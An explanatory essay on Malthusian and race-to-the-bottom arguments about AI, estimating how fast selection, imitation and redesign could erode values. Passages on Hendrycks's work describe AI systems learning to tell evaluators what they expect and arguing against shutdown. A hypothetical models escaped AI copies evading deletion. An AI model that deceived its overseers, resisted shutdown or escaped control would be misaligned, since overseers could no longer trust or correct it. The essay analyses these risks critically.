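# Malthusian and race-to-the-bottom arguments about AI, and the speeds they assume

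## What the arguments claim, and how to measure the speed of competition

Malthusian and race-to-the-bottom arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) predict what unchecked competition will do to workers, digital minds and the companies that build AI systems. Malthusian arguments are named after Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply, so that population growth cancels out gains in living standards. In a race to the bottom, each party gives up something all of them value to keep up with the others. Writers on AI have applied both ideas to a world where software does the work of people, and most of their conclusions are versions of three claims: copied minds will end up poor, competition will eliminate traits that people value, and rival developers will cut safety work to a minimum.

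The standard example of poverty among copied minds is a contract lawyer. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Hanson (1994) supposed that she exists as a brain emulation, or em, which is a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would and that anyone with the file can copy. She has no strong feelings about being copied, but agrees to it if the copy can earn enough to find its life worth living. Copies therefore keep being made, with borrowed money if necessary. The wage for contract law falls to about the lowest that any one such lawyer will accept, and copies of her make up a large fraction of the profession. In Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans*, Hanson said more exactly where the wage would settle. It falls to the cost of renting and running the hardware for one brain, plus that copy's share of the training cost,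 plus whatever premium is needed to bring a second em into the trade. That is close to subsistence, an income that just covers hardware and power for a digital mind, or food and shelter for a human. Hanson expected total wealth to rise meanwhile, so people who owned the right assets could get richer as pay collapsed.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Bostrom (2004) worried more about what competition removes. In one of his scenarios, emulated people start to buy skills they used to have. They use a specialist module for their accounts instead of doing the arithmetic themselves, and a certified module that makes better decisions than they would. A few hobbyists still do things for themselves, but they lose ground because they are less efficient. If this process runs to the end, the economy is enormous and may contain nobody who is conscious.

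Suppose two AI developers would each like to test a new model for six months before releasing it. One cuts its testing to three months and takes the other's customers. The other now has a reason to cut its testing to two months, and the cuts continue until the law or fear of embarrassment prevents more. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites one formal version of this argument, a 2020 model by Han and colleagues of developers competing under safety regulation.

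The poverty claim rests on the Malthusian mechanism, in which a population grows faster than its wealth until each member earns only enough to stay alive or keep running. If the population grows by 5 per cent a year and wealth by 3, income per head falls by about 2 per cent a year and halves in about 35 years. For the last two centuries wealth has grown faster than population, and Bostrom offered two reasons. People do not want as many children as they could support, and human reproduction is slow, at roughly one child per couple a year and a decade and a half to maturity. Digital minds would not face the biological limit, since a copy has adult skills as soon as it is made. They might also soon lose any reluctance to reproduce, because the ems that multiplied would be the ones that like copying themselves. *Superintelligence 17*, an online reading group's session on Bostrom's later book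 *Superintelligence*, adds that the population grows to the limit of its resources if newcomers draw on a common pool, and that requiring parents to provide for their own copies would prevent this.

### Where competition ends, and how long it takes

Most of this literature describes an end state, some of it deliberately. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith (2025) said the next 100 years were "up for grabs" and went on to discuss the very long term. Members of the reading group disagreed about how much the timing matters. One participant found the evolutionary arguments that wages must fall below subsistence in the long run clear enough, but asked "how soon is it going to happen?" and guessed "relatively quickly", on little evidence. Another replied that the end state matters more than when it arrives.

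That reply would be right if nothing could interrupt the process. But if the end state is a thousand years off, many things could interfere first, and an argument can be correct about the limit without establishing when it will be reached. In another exchange in *Superintelligence 17*, a participant hoped that settlers spreading through space could keep ahead of the Malthusian trap. The answer was that reachable volume grows at most with the cube of time, while a population can grow exponentially, and exponential growth always overtakes cubic growth eventually. That is true, but when it happens depends on the population's growth rate. A volume proportional to t³ grows at a rate of 3/t a year, so if the population grows by 1 per cent a year, room per person increases for the first 300 years. At 0.1 per cent, it increases for 3,000 years.

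Wages could also hold steady or rise before they fall. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* separates the short run from the long run (AGI is artificial general intelligence, software that can do any mental work a person can). In the short run, the number of AI workers may grow faster than the stock of factories and machines, which pushes human wages down, but technical progress may keep wages level or even raise them. In the long run, progress slows, land and energy run short, and wages below subsistence become highly plausible. We can't tell from the long-run outcome alone whether the decades before it would be bad or unusually good.

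### Four routes to the bottom

These arguments are hard to put timescales on, partly because competition can drive a population downwards by four routes, each of which runs at its own speed.

One is entry, in which new workers arrive and the wage falls for everybody, though nobody's character changes. Hanson wrote that entry is slowed because someone must arrange the loans and build the brains and bodies, the copies must learn each job, and the economy must absorb them. Bostrom gave much shorter times, with an emulated population that might double in "days or less" and a Malthusian transition that could come "almost instantaneously". His figures fit the copying of a file, but each copy also needs a computer to run on. There may be a quick first wave on existing computers, but after that the population can grow no faster than factories make new ones. As a rough calculation, suppose the wage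 starts at a hundred times the running cost and buyers spend a fixed total on such labour, so that doubling the number of workers halves their pay. Pay then falls to the running cost after between six and seven doublings, which takes a month and a half if the population doubles every week. If it doubles every two years, the fall takes thirteen years, or longer if demand grows.

Selection changes the make-up of a population without any individual changing, because some types grow faster than others and their share rises. For example, careless firms expand while careful ones shrink, though no firm changes how careful it is. The growth advantage measures the speed of selection. It is the difference in growth rate between two types, per year or per generation.

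Under imitation, parties copy those who do better. Strategic response is similar, except that a party reacts to what its rivals are doing, or works out what they will do and moves first. Neither requires anyone to go bankrupt, so the delay is the time it takes to notice and act, which for a company may be a few weeks. Bostrom saw that foresight could make the end state arrive sooner, because powers that expect to lose may drop the activities they value before any rival has overtaken them. Foresight can also help parties end a contest. Carlsmith pointed out that if a contest leaves every party worse off, all of them have a reason to coordinate and stop it, though he granted that this is hard to do.

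Deliberate redesign means changing a system's traits on purpose, for example by retraining a model. It can alter every copy at once, in the time one training run takes, and in whatever direction the designer wants. *The Selfish Machine* compares AI development to the domestication of animals, in which foresighted people breed for docility, and doubts that even a ruthless market would favour selfish systems under such planning. It concedes the danger if AI systems go feral and reproduce without human supervision. But designers also face market pressure. According to the research summary in *Moloch's bargain*, optimising models for competitive success eroded their alignment (their fit with what people intend) even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful.

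Writers often treat these routes as one. *Notes From Moloch*, a digest of an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, says that once one competitor gives up a shared value, the rest "must also sacrifice that value or be outcompeted and replaced". Sacrificing the value is imitation, which might take a month, while being outcompeted and replaced is selection, which might take centuries. Speeds can differ widely even within a single model. In a companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) worked an example in which a population adapts in about 145 generations by selection alone, 22 with inherited learning, and six when its members also search for improvements.

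### The arithmetic of selection

Selection between two types has a formula simple enough to work by hand. Suppose the favoured type grows at rate r₁ and the other at rate r₂, both exponentially, and write s for the growth advantage r₁ − r₂. If x is the favoured type's share, then x/(1 − x) is the ratio of the two populations, which gamblers would call the odds. One exponential divided by another is again an exponential, so the odds grow at rate s. Taking logarithms turns that into a straight line:

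ln[x/(1 − x)] = ln[x₀/(1 − x₀)] + s·t

Here x₀ is the favoured type's share when competition begins, and t is time. The share follows an S-shaped curve, but its log-odds rise at a constant rate. For this reason, *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, by the biologists Fink and Manhart (2026), compared ways of tracking a mutant's share. It found that straight-line forecasts from the log-odds do best in most cases. Forecasts from the raw share are often wrong, and those from its logarithm are too high once the mutant is common.

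The convergence time, or how long a competitive process takes to come close to its final state, now follows. Count 99 per cent as close. Going from 1 per cent to 99 per cent moves the odds from 1/99 to 99, so the log-odds must rise by 2 ln(99), which is about 9.2, and the time needed is 9.2/s. With a growth advantage of 1 per cent a year that comes to about 920 years. With 10 per cent a month it comes to 92 months, or a little under eight years. (The 10 per cent here is a difference between continuous growth rates. If the favoured type instead multiplies 1.10 times as much each month, the slope is ln(1.10), by the version of the formula in *Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution*, and the wait is just over eight years.)

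The growth advantage, s, has to be the difference between two growth rates. A ratio such as "twice as fast" doesn't give the speed of competition without the base rate. Growth of 2 per cent a year against 1 per cent gives s = 0.01, while 200 per cent against 100 per cent gives s = 1, which makes selection a hundred times faster. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, found this mistake in research on microbes. Six of the nine articles he checked gave only ratios of growth rates, so the speed of selection could not be calculated from them.

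The wait depends on the logarithm of the starting share, so a starting share ten times smaller adds only about 2.3/s to the wait.

| Starting share | Time to reach 99 per cent | With s = 1 per cent a year | With s = 10 per cent a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4.6/s | 460 years | 3.8 years |
| 1 in 100 | 9.2/s | 920 years | 7.7 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.8/s | 1,380 years | 11.5 years |
| 1 in a million | 18.4/s | 1,840 years | 15.3 years |
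| 1 in a billion | 25.3/s | 2,530 years | 21.1 years |

A type that starts at one in a million is below 1 per cent for half of the 18.4/s it takes to spread, and hardly anyone would notice it during that time. *Incorporating genetic selection into individual‐based models of malaria and other infectious diseases* makes the same point about advantageous genes, which are rare for most of the time they take to spread. Lo and Zhao call this delay the seed penalty. It has no upper bound, because selection can't spread a type whose starting share is zero. Bostrom thought a share of zero unlikely for people, because he assumed that some humans alive now would happily copy themselves and give up leisure if it helped them multiply.

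The speed of competition also depends on the length of a generation. Biologists usually measure the growth advantage per generation, which Chevin calculates by multiplying the advantage per unit of time by the generation time. A 10 per cent advantage per generation therefore needs 92 generations, however long a generation lasts. That is 2,300 years if a generation lasts 25 years, 46 years for AI models that developers replace every six months, and three months for software that copies itself daily. Fink and Manhart showed that measuring per growth cycle, which the experimenter sets, can rank the same mutants differently from measuring per generation, which depends on the microbes' growth. For AI, there is a similar choice between measuring by the developer's release schedule and by the rate at which copies multiply.

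All of this assumes that s is constant. Chevin describes two ways it can vary. The advantage may depend on how common each type already is, or it may shrink as the population approaches the limit its resources can support, falling to zero if both types can reach the same maximum number. The second case complicates Malthusian arguments, since a population at subsistence is by definition at that limit, where the ability to live on less matters much more than breeding speed. Lo and Zhao prove in their coevolution paper that, for AI types exposed to random shocks, the mean time for a rare type to become as common as the other is at least what the simple formula gives.

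### The competition window

A convergence time is useful mainly in comparison with the competition window, the period when competition runs unchecked before a rule, an agreement, a monopoly of power or a finished race ends it. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could close this window, meaning a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, which need not be a government. If convergence takes much longer than the window, the end state never arrives, even if the argument for it is sound.

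Harm can occur before convergence, though, so the comparison should also include how much damage is done by then. If a favoured type starts at 1 per cent of the population and has an advantage of 1 per cent a year, it has 2.7 per cent at the end of a century-long window, which is probably little cause for worry. With an advantage of 10 per cent a month and a window of five years, it also fails to converge, but it ends with 80 per cent and its average share over the five years is 27 per cent. Even average share is the wrong measure for some harms, because one laboratory that skips a test can cause a disaster while every other laboratory is still careful.

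What counts as harm also depends on whether one looks at a type's share of the total or its absolute numbers. Bostrom distinguished a type that loses its resources and dies out from one that survives, perhaps undiminished, as an ever smaller fraction of the whole. The formula gives only the fraction. If one type grows by 2 per cent a year and its rival by 3, the slower type falls to 1 per cent of the total after 920 years in our example, but is in theory about a hundred million times as numerous as when it started. Bostrom would still call that a disaster, because the rival has taken resources that could have gone to better lives, though someone who cares mainly about those already alive might not.

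Four questions apply to any argument of this kind. Which route does it rely on? How large a growth advantage does it assume or, where parties imitate or redesign, how large a gain and how quick a response? What is the starting share? How long is the window?

Bostrom answers some of these questions in his essay. His main route is selection, which anticipation speeds up. The starting share is a minority above zero, and the window stays open until a singleton forms. He gives no figure for the growth advantage. He observed instead that the long run "may actually be quite short" when emulations reproduce very fast, but fast reproduction only shortens the generation. If hobbyists and drudges both copy themselves daily at equal rates, their shares don't change. If the drudges have an edge of 1 per cent per daily generation, they grow from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in two and a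 half years. With an edge of 0.01 per cent, they need about 250 years.

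## Reasoned arguments that competition will remove what people value

Bostrom leaves out the growth advantage, and hardly any of the best-known arguments that competition will eliminate art, leisure, kindness or consciousness include a rate. Several include other numbers, from which we can sometimes calculate a rate or at least a limit on it.

### Hanson's dream time and fast-growing groups

Hanson, whose 1994 essay gave the example of the copied lawyer, made a more general argument in 2009. *This is the Dream Time* describes the present as a short exception between two long ages of poverty. Our foraging ancestors lived near subsistence, and most of what they did helped them survive and reproduce, even where their beliefs were false. Hanson expects our distant descendants to live in much the same way, scattered through space in separate local economies with little left to discover. People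 in rich countries today differ from both because wealth protects them from the consequences of their mistakes. They can have few children, spend heavily on medicine that (in Hanson's view) doesn't make them healthier, and act on odd political or religious ideas, and still live long and comfortably. He calls this period the dream time and its values "non-adaptive", meaning roughly that people who act on them leave fewer descendants.

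He gives two reasons why it must end. One is that growth can't continue for ever. If income doubled only once a century, in a million years it would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰, and the galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. The other is that some groups, such as Hutterites and Mormons, grow much faster than their neighbours. Unless a strong central power prevents it, such groups will eventually outgrow the economy, and income per person will fall to near subsistence. (Hanson thinks people will be basically happy even so.)

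A million years is much longer than the argument needs. Growth by a factor of 10⁷⁰ takes about 233 doublings, or about 23,000 years at one doubling a century. Bostrom (2009) put recent world economic growth at about 3 per cent a year, and at that rate the same growth takes about 5,500 years. Both figures overstate how long growth could continue at those rates, because they are based on every atom in the galaxy supporting as much income as the whole world has now, and even light needs about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. So growth must slow within thousands of years and may slow much sooner. The dream time could also end while the economy is still growing, if population starts to grow as fast as the economy. Bostrom put population growth at just over 1 per cent a year, so that rate would have to roughly triple before income per head stopped rising.

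Whether fast-growing groups can bring that about depends on how many of their children stay. Alexander, in his 2014 essay on Moloch, discusses Quiverfull, a Christian movement whose members have as many children as they can. According to its articles, if members start at 2 per cent of the population and have eight children when everyone else has two, they will be half the population within three generations. The arithmetic is right, because the ratio of members to everyone else starts at 2 to 98 and quadruples each generation. But according to one of the same articles, 80 per cent of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate, a couple with eight children is replaced by only 1.6 members, so the movement shrinks.

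Even if half the children stayed, Quiverfull would never become a majority. Its membership would double each generation, but the children who left would add to the rest of the population. If those who leave have two children like everyone else and nobody joins from outside, the movement's share settles at (4k − 1)/3, where k is the fraction who stay. That is one third if half stay and 73 per cent if four fifths do. Hanson has since predicted, in *Staying Like Foragers*, that our civilisation will probably fall and that descendants of groups like the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) may build its successors. To do this through birth rate alone, those groups would have to keep most of their children for many generations.

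### What selection would leave behind

In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson considers what our descendants will want. Evolution favours whatever produces more descendants in the long run. So far it has done this in humans through a mix of habits and desires that worked well enough in the environments where they evolved. Old habits often fail when the environment keeps changing, but a creature that knows it simply wants more descendants can work out what to do instead. Hanson therefore predicts that "with sufficient further evolution" our descendants, biological or artificial, will know directly and abstractly that descendants are what they value.

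Hanson doesn't think laws or social pressure would prevent this. If mobs punish anyone who breaks their norms, selection favours people who please mobs, and if a world government decides who may reproduce, selection favours people who please the government. Someone who builds a useful bridge but has fewer descendants as a result leaves fewer people inclined to build bridges. The only way he sees to avoid this is to stop evolution or slow it drastically. That would require a strong government over the whole civilisation, and he fears that such a civilisation would slowly rot.

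Hanson doesn't say how much further evolution is "sufficient". The growth advantage in his argument is that of a creature that understands the goal over one whose habits happen to serve it. This advantage is close to zero in a steady environment, because the habits already fit, and it increases as conditions change faster. The process would be slow for biological humans in any case. Bostrom points out that our instincts about having and raising children are far from the ones that would maximise descendants, and that evolution takes many generations to reshape behaviour.

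Bostrom's 2004 essay also explains why evolution has not eliminated pleasures that use many resources. Art, humour and other displays can advertise qualities that are hard to fake, such as intelligence or health, which helps people win mates and allies. Among emulations, a trusted company could test and certify those qualities directly, and the displays would then use resources without helping anyone compete. On this account, the growth advantage of giving up art is near zero, or even negative, until certification takes few resources. After that, it depends on what share of their resources people were putting into art. The essay does not estimate that share or when certification would reach that point.

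*Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala 2012) gives two biological cases in which evolution removed something that was no longer useful, at very different speeds. In a laboratory experiment, a strand of viral RNA that no longer needed most of its 4,500 bases, the chemical letters of its genetic code, was down to 220 after 74 generations. Fish that live in dark caves lose their sight over "a few thousand years at most". Each deletion directly raised the RNA's growth rate because a shorter strand takes less time to copy, and RNA copies itself quickly anyway. An unused eye is a smaller handicap, since it uses only some of a fish's energy, and fish generations are far longer.

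Bostrom's scenario of an economy without consciousness could resemble either case, or neither. If conscious experience takes up much of a digital mind's computing, minds without it have a large growth advantage and could take over quickly. If it requires no computing beyond what the work itself needs, minds gain nothing by losing it, and selection does not remove it.

### Alexander's four restraints

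Alexander expects a similar loss, but also asks why it hasn't happened already. He names the process after Moloch, the god to whom worshippers sacrificed children, because competition always lets people gain power by giving up something they love. In one of his examples, a few rats reach an island full of food and have time for art. Each has a dozen young, and the island soon holds ten thousand rats, which is all it can feed. One sect then gives up art to spend more time looking for food. In each generation, a slightly smaller share of its members die than of the other rats, and after a while no rat makes art.

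In this story, entry can crowd the island long before selection removes art. If every pair raises twelve young, two rats become more than ten thousand in five generations. But if the sect without art starts at 1 per cent of the rats and gains 1 per cent a generation on the others, it needs 920 generations to reach 99 per cent. Alexander also says that any sect that tried to revive art would be extinct "within a few generations", but that would take a growth advantage much nearer 100 per cent than 1 per cent.

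Alexander lists four things that have held competition back. The first is spare resources. The first animals to find a dead whale on the sea floor live in plenty until others arrive and breed, and he thinks humanity is now in a similar period. The second is physical limits. Slaves who don't eat or sleep do less work, and a woman can have only one baby every nine months. The third is that many contests reward people for giving others what they want. A coffee plantation can't cut quality so far that nobody buys its coffee, or wages so far that nobody will work there. The fourth is coordination, meaning an agreement plus some way of enforcing it, such as criminal law or students shunning a classmate who cheats.

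Alexander expects technology to undo the first three. Digital minds that can copy themselves would escape the limit on reproduction and use up the spare resources. Drugs and tracking devices would let a slave owner treat slaves more cruelly without getting less work from them. A robot that picks coffee would end the plantation's need to attract workers, and people without wages have little influence as customers. Better communication may help people coordinate, but he doubts that this will be enough. He thinks that if a superintelligence exists, it will have more than half of all power, which would make any agreement among everyone else useless.

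The timing in his argument therefore depends on technology, and he gives no dates. The restraints could fail at different times. For example, if a coffee-picking robot arrived decades before software that copies itself, plantation workers would lose their pay long before population growth used up the spare resources. After a restraint fails, the competition it held back still takes time to converge.

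Alexander's one claim about speed works against his pessimism. He expects the first superintelligence to improve itself so quickly that it could permanently suppress every rival. If he is right, competition would end, for better or worse, before the slower processes in his essay could finish.

### Christiano's reply: selection favours patience

In a 2013 blog post, *Why might the future be good?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed the assumption that natural selection favours selfishness. Suppose that one woman wants to fill the universe with happy people and one man wants to fill it with copies of himself. If she spent everything on happiness today, he would take over. She does better to survive, gather resources and defend herself, or to join with others to stop his expansion, and to spend what she has on happiness later. While she is gathering resources, she behaves as he does,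 so selection favours neither of them.

Christiano then had to explain why living things look so self-interested. His first explanation was that animals don't plan backwards from distant goals, so evolution gave them the immediate drives without which they wouldn't multiply. His second was that people can't pass on their values reliably. Children grow up with values of their own, and a charitable foundation has to hire staff to grow, who slowly pull it back towards the views of the population they came from. Machine intelligence might remove both obstacles, because a machine could plan over any length of time, and its makers or the machine itself could set its successor's values directly.

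On this view, selection favours patience. Patient investors earn higher returns and eventually hold much of the wealth. People who care what government looks like in a hundred years use their political influence on that rather than on winning today, and people who care about the future may have more children to shape it. If selection is efficient, Christiano expected, the most influential people in a thousand years will be those who care today about what happens then. He thought such long-term values were mostly altruistic. By his own standards, a mixture of humanity's long-term interests might be ten times worse than his own values, but probably not a thousand times. He also thought deliberate altruism creates so much more value than self-interest that altruists with only 1 per cent of the world's resources would create most of the good in it.

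A thousand years is one of the few durations given in this literature. For patient people to go from owning 1 per cent of all wealth to owning 99 per cent in that time, their wealth must grow about 0.9 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. That seems achievable for an investor, but it is much harder for a family, which would have to hand down the same values through forty generations.

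Christiano expected preferences about one's own life to die out under selection, so a person who mainly wants leisure or music now would lose out on his account as well as on Bostrom's. He also disagrees with Hanson less than it seems. Hanson claims that evolved creatures will behave roughly as if they valued descendants, and a patient altruist would behave that way too until she started spending her resources.

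Most of what people value can't be put off for ever, though, and the growth they give up by not waiting determines the speed of selection. Suppose two groups earn the same rate of return on their wealth. The savers reinvest the whole return, while the spenders use a fixed fraction of it on art, leisure or helping people now. The savers' wealth then grows faster by that fraction multiplied by the rate of return. The table shows how long the savers would take to go from 1 per cent of all wealth to 99 per cent.

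| Fraction of return that spenders use now | Return of 5 per cent a year | Wealth that doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Never |
| 1 per cent | 18,400 years | 110 years |
| 10 per cent | 1,840 years | 11 years |
| 50 per cent | 370 years | 2.2 years |

Christiano's altruist is in the top row, where the growth advantage is zero and convergence time has no limit. Bostrom's hobbyists, who keep doing things for themselves even though it puts them at a disadvantage, are lower down. Much of the dispute is about which row describes altruists, and the answer matters far more in the right-hand column. At ordinary growth rates, if people spent half of what they earn on things they enjoy, the savers would still have only 11 per cent of the wealth after a century. If wealth doubled every month, the savers would have nearly all of it in little more than a decade, even if everyone else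 spent just a tenth of what they earn.

A commenter on the post replied that Christiano was assuming a favourable order of events. Before much further evolution took place, people would have to build machines that plan ahead and keep their values, and give them the altruistic values that people still held at that point. The machines would also have to survive among rivals with shorter horizons or drifting values, and a design that keeps its values stable might be too inefficient to do so. The commenter added that many AI researchers seemed to prefer "heuristic soup" designs, which work by many rules of thumb and have no explicit long-term goal.

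Christiano conceded that values could change in important ways in the short term, particularly during a transition to machine intelligence, and that he hadn't addressed this. He thought people would more likely than not handle the problem, but put the chance below 90 per cent. He didn't change his view of the long run. He answered that a competitor that can't reason about the future is weak, unless it first wins some irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else.

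How serious the concession is depends on how values change. Selection at ordinary growth rates does very little in the short term. In the 5 per cent column, savers who start with 1 per cent of the wealth would have only about 2 per cent after thirty years, even if everyone else spent half their return. Imitation and deliberate redesign can change values much faster. So the commenter's worry is reasonable, but over a few decades it is mostly about what people and companies choose to do, unless machines make the economy grow many times faster.

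In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Crawford (2024) modelled Christiano's argument as competition between groups. People who care about the long term and have broadly decent values start at 1 per cent of the population, and everyone else cares only about the short term. With a growth advantage of 50 per cent a year, the decent group makes up 60 per cent of the population after ten years. With an advantage of 10 per cent a year, Crawford says it reaches 5 per cent within seven years, though his equation gives about 17 years. He leaves the unit of time open, so the same curve could be measured in decades instead of years.

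Crawford then adds fanatics, who care just as much about the long term but want something terrible. They start at 0.2 per cent of the population and have a growth rate of 1.8 per unit of time, against 1.5 for the decent group and 1 for the rest. The decent group climbs to just over 20 per cent at about the eighth step, then falls below 1 per cent by the twenty-first. Crawford doesn't find it plausible that either group would keep the higher growth rate permanently, and he sees no principled way to assign probabilities to the rates. But the example shows that selection for patience would also favour patient people with bad values.

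Crawford also doubts that caring about the future brings influence over it. People who think hard about the long term know how little they can foresee, and this may make them reluctant to do anything drastic. A politician with short-term aims can have a large effect on the future without caring about it.

### Natural selection among AI systems

The arguments so far concern competition among people, emulations or machines with human values. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, applies Darwin's argument to AI systems in general. Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. AI systems differ from one another, new ones resemble the old ones that developers build on, and some spread more widely than others. Hendrycks defines a system's fitness as how much it spreads, so a popular product is fit.

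Both useful and harmful traits can raise a system's fitness. Developers train a system to be truthful by rewarding answers that people believe to be true. When the system knows more than the people who judge it, this can teach it to tell them what they expect to hear. A system might also argue that being easy to switch off would make it less reliable, and so stay in service longer. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, calls a trait selfish if it expands AI systems' influence at the expense of humans, whether or not the system intends any harm. By that definition, software that puts people out of work is selfish even if it has no concept of a human, and so is a system that helps engineers build a more intelligent successor that they understand less well.

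This broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach, but also less alarming. Power looms spread because factory owners wanted them, and they put weavers out of work without having any intentions of their own. Selection is frightening in the way Hendrycks intends only if it favours systems that spread against people's wishes, and does so strongly enough to matter before people respond. Showing that his three conditions hold proves only that some selection will occur.

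Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, made a similar point in 2007 in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. He was answering Perry Metzger, who had compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravitation. Metzger thought that selection pressure would exist wherever resources were limited and competitors could pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky wanted to know how much selection there would be. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, he relied on Price's equation, a result from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, for a trait that offspring inherit exactly, it is:

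change in the average trait per generation = ρ × σ(trait) × σ(fitness)

Here σ(trait) is the standard deviation of the trait, a measure of how widely it varies. Likewise, σ(fitness) measures how widely reproductive success varies relative to its average, and ρ is the correlation between the trait and fitness. The change is small if any of these three is small.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI companies have an average of 10 per cent of their staff working on safety, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and that their yearly growth varies with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. If companies with more safety staff grow slightly more slowly, with a correlation of −0.1, selection lowers the average by 0.04 points a year. At that rate, the average would take 25 years to fall from 10 per cent to 9, or 50 years if companies retain only half of their differences from one year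 to the next. Selection of this kind is much slower than a deliberate decision by a chief executive, who can cut a company's safety team by as much in an afternoon.

Yudkowsky sets stricter requirements for large cumulative changes. The correlation has to last for many generations, copying has to be highly faithful, new variation must keep appearing, and births must often replace a significant fraction of the population. Companies do badly on several of these. Someone who leaves a successful firm to found another takes along only some of its habits, and large firms last for decades, so replacement is slow. Copying is also unreliable in the Quiverfull movement when most of its children leave.

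AI systems do better on some of Yudkowsky's requirements and worse on others. Copying a model's file passes on its traits exactly, and developers can replace most of the AI population within months. But exact copies add no variation, which comes mostly from training, when developers can change whatever they dislike. Faithful copying also supports both sides of the earlier dispute, because it would let selection act on machines' values and is what Christiano's altruists would need to keep their values from drifting.

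*The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, accepts much of the evolutionary framework but compares AI development to domestication. The comparison depends on who does the selecting, since a breeder decides which animals reproduce, whereas in feral evolution nobody decides and the animals that avoid capture leave more young. Hendrycks's example of truthfulness is a fair challenge to this comparison. A breeder can select only for what he can observe, so developers who reward answers that look honest may breed systems that are good at looking honest.

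In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make almost the same distinction as Boudry and Friederich. In "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from the environment in which the systems operate. Müller and Szathmáry, who are evolutionary biologists, and Steels, an AI researcher, are more worried about the ecosystem scenarios than Boudry and Friederich are. A press release from the Flemish academy KVAB, *AI wetenschappers en evolutionaire biologen waarschuwen voor autonome evolutie van AI* (2026), calls their article an opinion piece. The article draws on decades of experiments with digital evolution, but it is a warning about what could happen. Boudry replied in the same journal in July 2026. The blog prior probability, in *Is evolvable AI a threat?*, gives the title of his reply as *Domesticated,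 not feral*.

Müller and his co-authors say that evolvable AI "may soon emerge", and HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, reports their view that AI agents in particular may soon lead to systems that meet all the criteria for Darwinian evolution. That gives a rough date for when evolution could start. They make a separate argument about how quickly it could then produce something dangerous. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic by taking up genes that other bacteria have already evolved, without waiting for the right mutation. A language model might similarly predict which abilities it needs to survive and replicate, then find the code for them and add it to itself.

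Borrowing of this kind would mainly raise a variant's starting share of the population. In a hypothetical population of AI systems that have escaped human control, each system makes one new copy a month on average, and people find and delete each copy after an average of two months. The population then grows tenfold in under five months. If a variant appears that is half as likely to be deleted in any month, its growth rate is 0.25 a month higher than that of the others. Starting from one copy in a million, it needs about six years to reach 99 per cent of the population. If enough copies can borrow its way of avoiding deletion for it to start at 1 per cent, it needs about three years.

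All this depends on how quickly people delete the copies. If they took three weeks instead of two months, the escaped population would shrink, and even the new variant would grow only slowly. Open Forum notes that Müller and his co-authors themselves think breeder-like control would make catastrophe less likely. They and Boudry disagree mainly about whether developers will keep that control, which a formula for selection can't settle.

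## Arguments about what could end the competition first

Selection that needs centuries does little harm if something stops it within decades. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper for the Center for the Governance of AI, describes three conditions that could end the competition: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. Without any of them, Assadi finds it hard to see how people could avoid an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad, and the term excludes competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections.

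### Assadi's three conditions

A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that people don't want. One reason Assadi gives to expect such a government is a long trend towards larger units, from single cells to ant colonies and from bands of foragers to superpowers. But no state has ever ruled the whole world. Countries might hand over power voluntarily, but today's international bodies can do little to a state that defies them beyond withholding aid and access to markets. Assadi also warns against looking only at existing institutions. Someone in the year 600 predicting who would rule the Middle East and North Africa would probably have considered Persia and Byzantium and missed the rise of Islam.

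A world government could also come about by conquest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take some country from 15 per cent to perhaps 95. Britain's output rose about 17-fold relative to everyone else's, which would take a country from 15 per cent to only about 76. Reaching 95 per cent would require a 108-fold rise. A leader growing 3 percentage points a year faster than everyone else would need about 156 years to achieve that. If its economy doubled every month while the others did not grow, it would need less than seven months.

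But a country's economic output is a poor guide to whether it could conquer others. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons. If only one nuclear power learned to block missiles, it might conquer the world without getting any richer. If several countries accelerated at about the same time, the balance of power between them might hardly change.

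Coordination can work without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot a day. They enforced the system themselves. Agreements between states are harder, because rivals hide their strength and can't bind themselves to their promises. Assadi thinks technology might help with both problems. Cryptography might let a country prove one fact about its weapons without revealing others, and a country could pay a deposit that it loses if it breaks a treaty.

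Technology could help cheats just as much. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write software that would appear to verify nuclear disarmament honestly while secretly helping one side. The winning program could pass off an object with very little fissile material as a warhead. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid this problem by showing each other their code, but Assadi replies that systems resembling today's neural networks may understand their own code little better than we understand our brains.

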